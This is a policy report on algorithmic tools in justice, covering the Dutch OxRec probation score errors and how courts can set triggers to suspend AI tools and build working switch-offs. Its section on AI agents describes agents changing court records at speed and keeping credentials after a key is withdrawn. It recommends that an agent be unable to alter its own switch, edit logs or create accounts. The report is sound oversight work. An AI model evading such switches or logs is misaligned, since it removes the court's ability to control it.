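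In its press release, reproduced in Privacy-Web's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, the Inspectorate said that "approximately a quarter" of recommendations contained wrong estimates. That figure is not in the full report, and the Inspectorate has not explained it. It may be the share of recommendations with at least one wrong category, which would be 21% if every violent error coincided with a general one, 27% if they never coincided, and just under 26% if the two were independent. *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026) records that when a member of parliament asked about the quarter, the state secretary for justice replied with the separate figures of 21% for general errors and 6% for violent ones.

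The simulation counted every combination once, however rare it is in practice, so none of these figures is a share of real people. The 21% cannot be applied to the 43,500 scores a year to conclude that about 9,200 had the wrong category. The balance between scores that were too high and too low may also be different in real cases. Three of the four detention lengths in OxRec are six months or more, so long-term prisoners probably make up much more of the simulation than of the caseload. The swap lowered their scores and raised those of people who had not been detained, so scores that were too high may have been more common than the table suggests.

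Part of the 21% apparently comes not from the software errors but from leaving out migration background, which the developers' formula includes and the service could not lawfully use. Repairing the swap would therefore not have reduced the figure to zero.

### Old data from another country

The formula would have had weaknesses even if it had been installed correctly. Researchers at Oxford published it in 2016, using data on 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service applied it to convicted people who had never been in detention and to suspects who had not yet been convicted.

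Before the launch, the developers tested OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. It greatly overestimated their risk, so the developers lowered everyone's score by the same factor. This corrected the average but did not change the ranking. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. This means that when the tool compared a person who reoffended with one who did not, it ranked them in the wrong order about 32% of the time, instead of 25%. An AUC of 0.68 is ordinary for a risk score, and the American pretrial tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite did about as well.

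The Dutch version also defined 11 of the 13 facts differently. In the Swedish data, a person counted as having a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for children. The developers thought such differences might have contributed to the weaker results.

Nobody tested OxRec's predictions again after 2018, so their current accuracy is unknown. The Inspectorate's simulation didn't measure it either, because it compared the software's scores with the formula's results, not with whether people reoffended. A score that was "too low" in the simulation was lower than the formula would have given, but not necessarily lower than the person's real risk.

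### Neighbourhood and income

OxRec uses income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, but not ethnicity. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The probation service replied that OxRec contained no ethnic variables, and the minister said it selected on socio-economic status. The Inspectorate notes that neither gave evidence that the neighbourhood score was not a stand-in for ethnicity.

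The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. Under its standards, an organisation may use them only if they substantially improve the predictions, no reasonable alternative exists and the benefits outweigh the harm, among other conditions. The service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average, but such a small effect makes it hard to argue that the score substantially improves the predictions. Nobody has measured how much income contributes.

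The Inspectorate concludes that using the two facts in this way is prohibited. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), however, the state secretary agreed that ignoring such factors could make estimates less realistic, and said the service would remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions. It is still unclear whether they do, because the service never studied whether OxRec disadvantaged people with a migration background.

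### Why routine checks did not catch the errors

Each defect had a fairly simple check that would have exposed it:

| Defect | Check | Earliest opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped formulas | Calculate a few scores by hand, for people with and without detention | Before launch |
| Six-month rule | Compare the code with the published method, and retest after repairing the swap | Before launch |
| Wrong drug weight | Calculate one score by hand for a person who misuses drugs | Before launch |
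| No field for severe mental illness | Compare the entry form with the original list of inputs | Before launch |
| Old Swedish weights | Compare predicted with actual reoffending, group by group | 2020 |
| Neighbourhood and income | Recalculate the formula without them and compare accuracy and error rates by group | Before launch |

The formula was public, so someone could probably have calculated scores for ten invented people in an afternoon. This would have revealed the swap and the wrong drug weight but not the six-month rule, because people with short detentions were getting the right score for the wrong reason. The Inspectorate therefore recommends verifying the software again after every change.

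Reoffending data offered a second chance to catch the errors, because by 2020 two years had passed since the first scores. 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026), a letter to parliament, explains that the research centre WODC measures reoffending every two years, with separate figures for people leaving prison and people finishing community service or probation supervision. The probation service would still have had to match outcomes to individual scores and check detained and non-detained people separately. Suppose OxRec gave 1,000 people in each group an average risk of 40%, and 46% of the detained group and 34% of the other group reoffended. The predicted and actual totals would both have been 800, so an overall check would have shown no error.

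However, small errors are hard to find using outcome data. A court would need the outcomes of about 4,700 drug users to have an 80% chance of detecting that a figure of 38% should have been 40%, and it still would not know the cause.

None of these checks happened, mainly because no single person or body was responsible for the algorithms. Expertise was scattered across the three organisations. The Inspectorate found too few software tests and no plans for periodic validation. The service had assessed the privacy risks of its advisory work, as data protection law requires, but the assessment did not mention algorithms. The developers' Dutch study may also have given false reassurance, because it tested the formula on research data and did not test the program that officers used.

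Officers saw the percentage but not the weights behind it, so they could not tell which facts had produced a high score. According to a letter on the government site Officiële bekendmakingen, the Inspectorate had reviewed how officers prepare their advice and was mostly positive. It had checked whether the advice was usable and suited the person concerned, but not how the risk score was calculated. Advice can meet both criteria even when the score is wrong.

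### Installation error and drift

The version history, code and design documents showed that the three software errors dated from the launch. A population stability index, or a cumulative sum chart with a baseline from the tool's own first months, would not have detected them for years. Both methods might have raised an alarm in autumn 2025, when the service repaired the swap and similar people suddenly began to get different scores.

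The Swedish data are a different kind of problem. The formula did not fit the Dutch population well in 2018, so some of the mismatch was there from the start. Drift may have added to it since then, but without any validation after 2018, nobody can say how much.

### The defence: officers decide

The ministry and the probation service argue that OxRec never decided anything. Officers interviewed the person, collected records and worked through a questionnaire on nine areas of life, such as housing, debts and addiction, then used the score as a "mirror" to test their own judgment. The service also points to research suggesting that professional judgment combined with an algorithm leads to better advice than judgment alone. A faulty OxRec may well have been better than none, since the swap did not change the relative ranking of people who shared the same wrong formula.

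But the score had more influence than the word "mirror" suggests. Officers' final judgments matched OxRec's category 78% of the time, though, as with other override figures, this does not show what they would have decided without the score. A VU Amsterdam study cited by the Inspectorate found that the OxRec score and the criminal record influenced these judgments most. It did not find OxRec decisive overall, but OxRec was the most important factor for violent reoffending. Some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and sometimes settled doubtful cases, while others stressed that they could depart from it.

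The service's training encouraged officers to defer to OxRec. A training podcast told them that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also said that if OxRec rated someone a low risk and the officer thought medium, the officer could check whether the score was only a point or two from the cutoff and adjust their judgment accordingly. But scores for general reoffending were off by about five points on average, so a difference of a point or two was meaningless.

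The state secretary told parliament that there were no known cases in which an algorithm had demonstrably led to an unjustly heavier sentence. This is weak evidence that the errors were harmless, because the ministry also says nobody can establish afterwards whether they changed any advice. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal briefing for the state secretary, acknowledges that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. The Inspectorate did not study how far the errors affected advice or judgments, so the harm to individuals is unknown.

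### How the service stopped using OxRec

The Inspectorate told the heads of the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025, and the ministry also learned of them in the middle of that year. In its final report in December, the Inspectorate advised the service to repair the installation errors as soon as possible, and to suspend OxRec temporarily if it could not do so quickly. The inspectors added that, according to the service, a suspension would seriously disrupt its work.

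The probation service itself decided to pause OxRec, in consultation with the prosecution service, the judiciary and the prison service. The pause began on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Officers kept assessing the risk of reoffending with the same questionnaire and their professional judgment. Instead of consulting the score at the end, they could ask a colleague to review the assessment.

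By then about seven months had passed since the first warning. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool roughly 25,000 more times in that period, though the later uses came after the swap had been repaired. In the answers to Struijs, the state secretary said the service had not stopped sooner because so many officers used OxRec that new working arrangements took time to prepare. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tool was only a mirror. If officers had already formed a judgment before they saw the score, they should have been able to work without it fairly quickly. The service could at least have warned judges in the meantime that the scores were unreliable, and nothing in the ministry's account suggests that it did.

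The service wants to use OxRec again once it has made all the improvements and fully verified the software. The state secretary promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. By early December the ministry did not appear to have published one, and there was no public sign that OxRec was back in use. The Algorithm Register lists the tool as "in use", but that entry was last changed on 15 December 2025, before the pause.

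### Is a statistical formula AI?

The probation service told the inspectors that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning while people use it. It had therefore taken no steps to prepare for the EU's AI Act. The Inspectorate disagreed, because under Article 3(1) of the Act an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but is only required to infer from its inputs how to produce an output such as a prediction. The inspectors considered that OxRec meets this requirement because its developers used a statistical method, Cox regression, to learn the weights from data on people whose later conduct was known. They classed it as a high-risk system that must comply by August 2030. OxRec falls outside the Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling only because an officer makes the final assessment.

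Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, agree about adaptation but consider the question of inference unsettled. In Cox regression, people choose which facts to use and how to combine them, and the computer only calculates the weights. A neural network can discover on its own that, say, young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. A court could reasonably decide that only systems like the neural network infer enough to count as AI. But some spam filters also only calculate weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists routinely call them machine learning. The European Commission's guidelines favour a broad reading and exempt only very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

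A broad reading of the Act's definition of AI could cover much of the everyday statistics used in education, lending and medicine. But a narrow reading would exclude scores that can affect a person's liberty, even though the Act specifically lists the assessment of reoffending risk as a high-risk use.

It is also hard to decide consistently which tools count as AI. The probation service uses three other tools, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The Inspectorate decided that these are not AI, because people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues find this unconvincing, since the rules also came from statistical research. They add that a tool officers complete on paper would not count as AI, because the Act covers only machine-based systems.

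A court should monitor any tool whose score reaches a judge, whether or not the law calls it AI. A programmer can swap two formulas by mistake in a spreadsheet as easily as in a neural network, and calculating scores by hand is much easier with a simple formula. The three sex-offence tools kept running during the pause, and the inspectors found no errors in how the software calculates their individual scores. But nobody has checked whether STATIC-99R's risk categories match actual reoffending in the Netherlands, and there is no known Dutch validation of the other two. A risk of 19.6% counts as "high" in STATIC-99R, while in OxRec only a general risk above 50% does. Officers see no percentage for STATIC-99R, so they and the judges they advise could easily misread it.

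## Deciding when to suspend a tool

Dutch probation officers kept using OxRec for about seven months after the inspectors' first warning, partly because the service had no other way of working ready. A court can avoid much of that delay by deciding, before a tool goes live, what will trigger its suspension and who may order it. The EU's AI Act settles some of this in advance, more than India's draft regulations do.

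### What the law requires

From December 2027, a court in the EU must suspend a high-risk tool if it has "reason to consider" that using the tool as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. That wording, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, means the court doesn't need proof that anyone suffered harm or an explanation of the fault. A probation service may keep sensitive operational data out of its reports to the provider and the regulator, but it still has to suspend the tool.

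The Act is less clear about how large the risk has to be. It takes its definition of risk from the EU's market surveillance law, under which a product presents a risk if the possible harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. Every legal research assistant makes some mistakes, so a court has to decide what error rate it will accept. If it writes that limit down beforehand, its decision will be much easier to defend. The Act also mentions no measure short of suspending "the use of that system". If a tool fails on only one type of case, stopping its use for those cases probably satisfies the duty, because the remaining use no longer presents the risk, but nobody has tested that reading yet.

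A provider must act on a breach of the Act even if the breach involves no risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the courts that use it. Withdrawing a tool only keeps it from reaching new customers, whereas disabling or recalling it takes it out of use. A court told that its supplier has withdrawn a tool should therefore not assume that its own copy has stopped working. A court that built its own tool has the duties of both a provider and a user.

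Regulators can also order a stop, but probably too slowly to be a court's main protection. The provider has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and the authority may order measures within seven days of the report, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. An order could therefore arrive about three weeks after the provider learned of the problem. If the responsible company or court then fails to act, the authority can itself restrict or prohibit the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*.

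The Supreme Court of India's draft regulations expressly provide for suspension when someone uses a prohibited tool, but not when a permitted tool is inaccurate. Under regulation 21, if a court breaks one of the bans in regulation 20, such as the ban on risk scores, the AI Committee may suspend the system "after due enquiry". For an inaccurate transcription tool, the draft only requires the AI Secretariat to start "remedial measures" without delay, and makes continued use depend on the audit findings. Those measures probably include suspension, but a supplier could argue that the drafters deliberately named suspension in only one of the two regulations. Regulation 16 would support that argument because it creates a presumption in favour of adopting AI and requires any restriction to be reasonable, no wider than the problem, and backed by written reasons.

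Even a prohibited tool could keep running for some time, because the draft sets no deadline for the enquiry and the committee may go three months between meetings. National Law University, Jodhpur therefore proposes suspending such a tool during the enquiry and withdrawing it if the enquiry confirms the breach. The university also wants the national Apex Body to have two powers that the draft leaves out. The body could suspend, revoke or change an approval when audits or incident reports cast doubt on a tool's accuracy, fairness or security. It could also order an immediate stop, pending technical review, if there is evidence of a serious risk to judicial integrity, data security or fundamental rights.

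These proposals would close the gap on accuracy, and a national power makes sense for a tool that many High Courts share. But a national body would be slower than a local one to act on a fault in a single courthouse. The draft already lets each AI Committee issue supplementary directions for its own courts, and a committee could use one to let a named officer suspend a tool the same day.

The Judiciary of Kenya's AI policy also sets no result at which a tool must stop, although supervisors check the accuracy of administrative tools every quarter and staff log every incident. Its impact assessment form has a blank field for "decommissioning conditions", which would be a good place to write the triggers before anyone approves the tool.

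### Seven triggers

A stop is automatic if it follows from the facts without anyone judging whether it is worthwhile. Either software or an officer with no discretion can carry it out.

| Trigger | Evidence that is enough | Automatic stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious error rate above the limit | One sample far above the limit, or two in a row above it | Yes |
| Single grave incident | A person has confirmed the error against the original | No, but similar cases pause while staff look for the cause |
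| Gap between groups | One group's own error rate is above the limit | Yes, for that group |
| Security breach | A credible sign of intrusion, leaked files or tampering | Yes, for the whole tool |
| Unapproved update | A changed version record, or unusual changes on the reference set | Yes, until the new version passes or the old one is back |
| Use outside the approved purpose | One confirmed use | Yes, for that use only |
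| Loss of monitoring | A missed check or missing logs, after a short grace period | Yes |

An error limit needs to allow for chance. Suppose the limit is 5% and the court checks 300 random cases. A tool with a true error rate of 4% would still exceed the limit, with more than 15 errors, in about 15% of samples. If the court suspended the tool every time, staff would soon lose faith in the rule. A better rule uses Wilson's formula to estimate a range for the true error rate. If the sample has 23 or more errors, the whole range lies above 5%, and the court suspends the tool at once. If it has 16 to 22, the court adds checks in high-stakes cases and draws a second sample of 300, then suspends the tool if that sample also has more than 15 errors. This rule would wrongly suspend a tool with a 4% error rate about 2.5% of the time, and would suspend one with an 8% rate about 96% of the time.

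*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) instead puts the burden of proof on the tool, which in safety-critical uses would have to meet its threshold even at the unfavourable end of the confidence range. With a 5% error limit and 300 checks, that allows at most seven errors, and a tool with a true error rate of 4% would fail about nine times in ten. This stricter rule suits custody cases and tools seeking their first approval. Elsewhere, it would shut down acceptable tools because the court could check only a small sample.

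One grave error hardly changes a tool's error rate, so courts need a separate rule for single incidents. A court that accepts a 4% rate of serious errors has already accepted about 40 in every 1,000 cases, so it can't suspend the tool whenever one turns up. It should act on a single error that took effect and did grave harm, such as a mistranslation that kept someone in custody, or one of a kind that nobody found in testing. Staff should then run the same case and several similar ones through the tool again. If the error recurs, the court should stop using the tool for that kind of case until someone has fixed the cause. If it doesn't, the court should still check more of those cases for a while, because language models can give different answers to the same input.

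Gaps in error rates between groups are harder to turn into a rule. If the error rate for Vietnamese translations is clearly above the limit, the court should suspend the tool for Vietnamese, whatever the rate for Spanish. If both rates are below the limit but one is twice the other, the court should first find out whether human translators show the same gap. Suspending tools automatically for any gap would also rule out every risk score, since some gaps in their error rates are unavoidable. The court has to choose beforehand which gap counts and how large it may be. Suspending a tool for one language sends litigants who speak it back to a slower queue, so they should get priority for interpreters and translators.

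A credible sign of a security breach is enough to suspend a tool, because waiting for certainty can give a sealed file time to leak, and nobody can take it back once it has. The other three triggers concern the terms on which the court approved the tool. If an update falls outside the agreed plan, the court is running something it never tested. A clerk who uses a civil drafting tool on a criminal motion is also putting it to an untested use, but the tool may be working perfectly and only the new use has to stop. India's draft would require separate approval for that use, with reasons. In the EU, a public authority must not use a high-risk system at all if it finds that the system is missing from the EU's database.

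Without the last trigger, the easiest way for a court to stay under its error limit would be to stop counting errors. The *Judicial AI Assessment Tool for Courts* has a court pause a tool whenever the court's own procedures fall short. That rule is too strict for minor gaps in paperwork, but it is right when a court has stopped counting errors. A grace period of a few weeks allows for illness and holidays, but there should be none if the tool handles custody cases and nobody can see its logs.

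### Graded responses

Most faults don't require suspending the tool entirely. The time limits below are suggestions, since neither the EU's Act nor India's draft sets any for these steps.

| Response | When it fits | Who may order it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to users | Users can spot the fault themselves | Supervising officer | Same day |
| Extra checking | The evidence is unclear | Supervising officer | Next working day |
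| Removal for some case types | The fault affects one language, courthouse or type of case | Supervising officer, subject to the committee's review | Same day, with review within a week |
| Rollback | The fault began with an update and the old version is still sound | Supervising officer and the head of IT | Within a day |
| Full stop | A breach, an unknown cause or a fault across all cases | Supervising officer or duty judge, subject to the committee's review | Within an hour, with review in three working days |

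A warning is easy to issue, but it depends on busy people remembering it, and it doesn't help with omissions that a reader can't see. Rolling back to an earlier version lets the court keep its tool, but that version may have a security hole or may not reflect a recent change in the law.

Rollback can also destroy evidence. *Chapter IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of that part of the Act, prohibits a provider investigating a serious incident from altering the system, before telling the authorities, in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes. A court should likewise save the faulty version's outputs, settings and logs before it changes anything.

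One person should be able to order an interim stop, because a needless stop usually does less harm than waiting for a committee to assemble. The tool then stays off until the committee decides. If the stop expired after three days, a faulty tool could come back into use just because the committee had not met. The committee also needs a deadline, or a sound tool could stay off while it delays. Individual judges can stop using a tool in their own cases at any time, but that protects only the people who appear before them.

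Severity levels help staff decide how fast to act. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes three. Critical incidents affect personal freedom, fundamental rights or judicial decisions. Significant incidents affect administrative procedures or data integrity, and minor ones are technical errors without legal consequences. The university would let the authority in charge set the deadline for each level. For a critical incident, a court might require a decision within an hour on whether to suspend the tool temporarily. It might allow a working day for a significant incident and leave minor ones for the next scheduled review.

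The levels should be changed so that staff classify an incident by its worst likely consequence, whichever part of the court's work it started in. As the levels stand, if a filing checker wrongly rejects a claim on the last day it can be filed, the incident would count as "significant", the middle level, because it affects an administrative procedure. But the claimant may lose the case for good. A leak of a protected witness's address might also end up there.

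### A worked decision

Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases a month and makes serious errors in 4% of them, while staff working by hand make them in 1%. The court needs two weeks to find the cause. If the tool keeps running, it will handle about 500 more cases:

extra serious errors = 500 × (4% − 1%) = 15

If the court stops the tool, staff have to do those 500 cases by hand. At an extra half-hour each, that takes 250 hours, or three to four people working full-time for the two weeks. The court therefore uses about 17 staff hours for each serious error it avoids (250 divided by 15).

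Suppose that correcting a serious error later takes 30 hours of staff time on average, including a new hearing. Stopping the tool then costs 250 hours and saves 450, before anyone counts the harm to the litigants. If a correction took only 10 hours, stopping would save just 150, and the harm to litigants would have to justify the rest. The other assumptions matter as much:

| Assumption | Serious errors avoided by stopping | Staff hours | Hours per error avoided | Stop if an error costs 30 hours? |
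|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 15 | 250 | 17 | Yes |
| Staff make errors in 3% of cases | 5 | 250 | 50 | No |
| Staff make errors in 5% of cases | None (5 more occur) | 250 | – | No |
| Manual work takes two extra hours a case | 15 | 1,000 | 67 | No |
| Reviewers catch 60% of all errors, by tool or by hand | 6 | 250 | 42 | No |

The 4% is an estimate. If it comes from 300 checks, the true rate could be between 2.3% and 6.9%, and avoiding one error could take from about 38 hours at the lowest rate to about 8 at the highest. If avoiding an error is worth 30 hours, the decision would change only if the true rate were below about 2.7%, which is near the bottom of the range. The court would therefore gain little by waiting for a larger sample.

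The length of the stop does not change the number of staff hours needed to avoid each error, because the errors avoided and the hours worked rise together. It does affect whether staff can keep up. If they have only 100 hours to spare in the two weeks, they can do 200 cases by hand, and the other 300 have to wait. If waiting does comparable harm in more than 15 of those 300 cases (5%), the stop does more harm than it prevents. That could easily happen if the cases are bail applications and people are held in custody while they wait.

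Suspending the tool for only some cases often solves this problem. Suppose 100 of the 500 cases are high-stakes, and the tool makes serious errors in 9% of them and in 2.75% of the rest, which gives the same 4% overall. Doing only the high-stakes cases by hand takes 50 hours and avoids eight errors, or about six hours per error. Doing the other 400 by hand would take 200 hours and avoid seven errors, or about 29 hours per error. Suspending the tool for only the high-stakes cases therefore avoids more than half the errors that a full suspension would, with a fifth of the work and no delay for anyone.

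Human work may also be worse than people assume. With no AI involved, the Los Angeles baseline for default judgments that the court should have refused was also 4%. A court with no baseline can't tell which row of the table it is in. An old baseline may overstate how accurate the staff are now, because they lose practice once a tool takes over the work. The court should therefore occasionally count the errors in a batch of cases done by hand.

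A tool can still be riskier than ten clerks with the same error rate. The clerks' mistakes tend to be scattered, while a tool may make the same one in every case of a certain kind. If a summariser always omits the limitation defence, its errors all fall on litigants who rely on that defence. Those litigants would be much safer with a clerk who had the same overall error rate.

A court in the EU can use this arithmetic to set its limits in advance. Once the duty to suspend applies, the court has to suspend the tool whatever the staff costs, because Article 26 contains no exception for them.

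### Limits that people game or ignore

When a court uses a tool's error rate to decide whether to keep it running, people who depend on the tool have a reason to influence that rate. A clerk can call a borderline error minor, and a manager can draw the sample from the clearest recordings. A fixed list of serious errors and a random sample make this harder, and a yearly sample by an outside auditor shows whether it is still happening. If the auditor finds errors in 8% of cases and staff reported 3% for the same period, the court should treat its own monitoring as lost, which is itself a trigger for suspension.

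A committee can also set a limit that no tool will reach, or raise the limit when a popular tool comes close. Saparning suggests recording every decision rule and its version so that nobody can quietly change one. Publishing the limit with each result would give much the same protection, and any court could do it.

It is easier for a committee to ignore a limit than to game it. It can agree that the result is worrying, ask for more data and leave the tool running. Sometimes that is the right decision, for example if reviewers have become stricter since the last sample. But the committee should then sign and publish its reasons and set a date, perhaps two weeks away, when the tool stops unless the committee decides again. India's draft requires reasons for restricting a tool but not for keeping a faulty one running. National Law University, Jodhpur complains that regulation 21 does not require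 the committee to give reasons, though regulation 16 already requires them for restrictions.

### Who should hold the power over judges' tools

A government that can switch off a judge's research tool could slow down a court whose rulings it dislikes. It could also keep a faulty tool running because the tool saves money. These risks are greatest where a ministry builds the tool. In the EU, the ministry would then be the provider, so if a high-risk tool breaks the rules, Article 20 of the AI Act may oblige the ministry to disable software that judges are using.

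The Act separates the regulator from the government. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, member states must assign supervision of court and law enforcement tools to their data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions, including independence. An order withdrawing a drafting tool from every court in the country would probably respect the Act's ban on interfering with judicial work, because it would not tell any judge how to decide a case. An order aimed at one court would be much harder to defend.

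India's draft keeps the power within the judiciary. Six of the Apex Body's members are judges, including a Supreme Court judge as chair, and the IT ministry has one seat out of at least 12. If the body gained the emergency power that Jodhpur proposes, the government could not use it alone. District judges could still worry, since their superiors would control the tools they work with. They would have some protection if every suspension came with written reasons and applied to a tool or a type of case, never to a named judge.

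Security emergencies are the main exception. A ministry that hosts a court's tool and sees an intruder copying sealed files can't wait for a committee of judges. It should immediately cut the connection and notify the court, and the judges should then decide within days whether the tool stays off. The court also needs the power to stop the tool without asking the ministry.

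## Building a switch-off that works

To suspend a tool, a court has to be able to turn it off and then get through the day's cases without it. Turning it off mainly requires knowing where it connects to the court's systems. Keeping enough staff who can do the work by hand is harder, especially once the tool has been running for years.

### Why a court needs to be able to stop a tool

Monitoring reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. Take a tool like the one in the worked decision above, which handles 1,000 cases a month and makes 30 more serious errors a month than staff would:

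extra serious errors = 30 × (months to detect the fault + months to stop the tool)

Suppose the court takes two months to detect the fault and then seven to stop the tool, about as long as the Dutch probation service took after its first warning. Over those nine months, the tool makes 270 extra errors. Detecting the fault a month sooner cuts that to 240, but stopping the tool within a day of detection cuts it to about 60. Monitoring without a stop still has some value, because the court can warn users, check more output and correct old cases.

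Those measures work best when the court knows what is wrong. If staff know that a transcription tool drops the word "not", they can listen to the audio wherever a negative matters. But if they know only that the error rate has doubled, they have to recheck everything, which may take as long as doing the work by hand. Stopping the tool prevents new errors even before anyone has found the cause. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab call safety stop mechanisms essential, and define them as ways to halt a system quickly, isolate the harmful part and correct it before the system resumes.

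Being able to switch a tool off also protects a court's authority to decide how to keep its record, which filings to accept and what its judges read before a hearing. If the court can't stop a program that does part of this work, it has handed some of that authority to whoever can. This argument is slightly too broad, because it also applies to electricity and case management systems, which courts can't easily do without. But a court has more reason to insist on being able to remove a drafting tool, because the tool supplies some of the words in an order, while a case management system stores the order as the judge wrote it.

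### Can't the judge just ignore it?

A switch may seem redundant if judges are free to disregard a tool. CEPEJ holds that courts should not require judges to use AI output or to give specific reasons for departing from it. India's draft regulations give the officer supervising a tool full discretion to accept, modify or reject its output.

This reply is somewhat persuasive for a risk score or a draft order, which a judge can put aside. It doesn't work for a filing checker, because a wrongly rejected claim never reaches the judge. A judge also can't correct an omission without knowing about it. Even output that a judge later rejects may have influenced them, as in the Spanish experiment where people judged less accurately when they saw wrong advice first.

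CEPEJ warns of a "bubble effect", in which a judge impressed by an AI system stops consulting the original sources. It also recommends that judges should not have to activate AI themselves, and that procedural law should determine when courts use it. A tool that runs by default needs somebody who can stop it for everyone, because otherwise each judge would have to discover the same fault separately.

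Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse their output. As a separate requirement, those people must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act requires these abilities only as far as is proportionate. This duty, like the other high-risk rules, applies to court tools from December 2027.

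### Five ways to disable a tool

Many court AI tools follow roughly the same steps. The court's case management system sends the tool a document and an access key, a long password that identifies the court's software. The tool returns its output, and the case management system saves it. A court can interrupt this process at several points, but each option leaves part of the system running or leaves data behind.

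The least disruptive switch-off is a setting that turns off one function, perhaps for one courthouse or type of case. It can take effect within minutes, and everything else keeps working. However, the setting may only hide a button, while an overnight job still summarises new filings and staff can still log in through the supplier's website. After changing the setting, somebody should submit a test document by each of these routes and confirm that the tool produces no output.

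Withdrawing the access key stops every request that uses it, including those from forgotten background jobs. It doesn't stop requests made with other keys, such as one left over from the pilot. Sessions that are already open may continue until they expire. If several tools share the key, they all stop. If a program on the court's own server doesn't need a key, staff have to shut down the program itself.

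Blocking the tool at the network means refusing all traffic between it and the court, which DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab call "boxing". This is the right first step if an intruder is copying files, because it doesn't depend on the tool's software responding to a command. But it doesn't stop a clerk at home from using the tool over a different network, and it can't recover files that have already left. It can also cut off other services, such as the court's email, which a large cloud company may run from the same addresses as the translation tool.

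Suddenly blocking a tool can also cause new problems. If a filing checker stops responding, the case system might hold every new filing in a queue until a time limit passes. The court should decide in advance what the system will do when this happens. For most filings, the safe option is to accept the document, record the time and let a clerk check it later.

To roll a tool back, the court needs the old program and the model, settings and glossary that went with it. If the tool learns from clerks' data, the court also needs a copy saved before the fault began. Rollback can't fix a fault that was there from the start, as with OxRec, where the Dutch service had no sound version to return to.

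None of these steps removes what the tool has already produced. The Dutch software copied OxRec scores into reports for the courts, and switching off OxRec did not remove them. A court therefore has to find the stored scores, summaries and drafts and replace them with a notice in the working file. It should keep a sealed copy, because investigators and the parties may need to see what the judge saw. The search depends on good logs. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab want suppliers to keep an audit trail of all outputs, with the tool version and the responsible person for each decision. Even with good logs, the search will miss printed copies, text pasted into an order, and reports already sent to a prison.

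### When an AI agent can change records

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps with little human direction. National Law University, Jodhpur points out that agents act on court systems, such as by filing or scheduling, while other tools produce output for review. India's draft lets courts use AI to schedule hearings and generate summonses, subject to approval and supervision. The draft mentions autonomous agents among the concerns of the national Apex Body but does not define them or set controls for them.

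A judge can't ignore a hearing that an agent has already moved. An agent that reschedules a case every ten seconds changes 360 cases in an hour, so even stopping it within the hour could be far too slow.

Stopping an agent halfway can also do damage. Suppose it has to move 200 hearings and begins by cancelling them all. If an officer stops it after it has rebooked 50, the other 150 cases have no date. An agent that finishes each case before starting the next would leave at most one case incomplete. Clerks can reverse many changes if the log records the old entry as well as the new one, but they can't unsend a summons, so someone has to telephone the person who received it.

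The agent also holds credentials for the court's own system, which may stay active after the court withdraws its key to the provider. The agent should have its own account, with permission to do only its task. If it uses a clerk's login, the court can't cut it off without locking out the clerk, and the log won't show which of them made a change. The account should not be able to alter the switch, edit the log or create other accounts.

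The Jodhpur proposals would require a log of every action, permissions approved before use, and a human checkpoint before any change to court records. The checkpoint is the most valuable, but a clerk who has to approve 300 changes a day will probably stop reading them. A court could keep individual approval for steps that are hard to reverse, such as issuing a summons or rejecting a filing, and let clerks approve routine changes in small batches. It could also cap the agent at, say, 20 changes an hour, so that a faulty agent that went unnoticed for three hours could alter at most 60 records.

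### One switch or many, and who holds them

A dozen court tools may run on the same model, as National Law University, Jodhpur notes. Separate switches let a court turn off its summariser and keep its translator. But if the shared model is at fault, an officer who needs five minutes for each tool will take an hour to stop all 12. A court with several tools therefore needs a switch for each function, a master switch for each model, and an up-to-date list of which tools use which model. It should use the master switch sparingly, because few courts have the staff to run 12 manual procedures at once.

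At least two people at the court should be able to operate the switch without the supplier's help whenever the tool is running, including at night if it processes filings then. Article 26 of the AI Act requires courts to give oversight of high-risk tools to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior technician who knows which key to withdraw but fears a reprimand for doing so lacks the necessary authority.

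One person should be able to turn the tool off, but turning it back on should require two, one of them acting for the judges. Requiring two people to turn it off would make it harder for an angry employee or an intruder to disrupt the court, but it would also delay an emergency stop. The second rule guards against a manager who quietly restarts a suspended tool to clear a backlog. Each use of the switch should automatically alert the AI committee and leave a record that the person who used it can't edit.

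### Keeping the court separable from the tool

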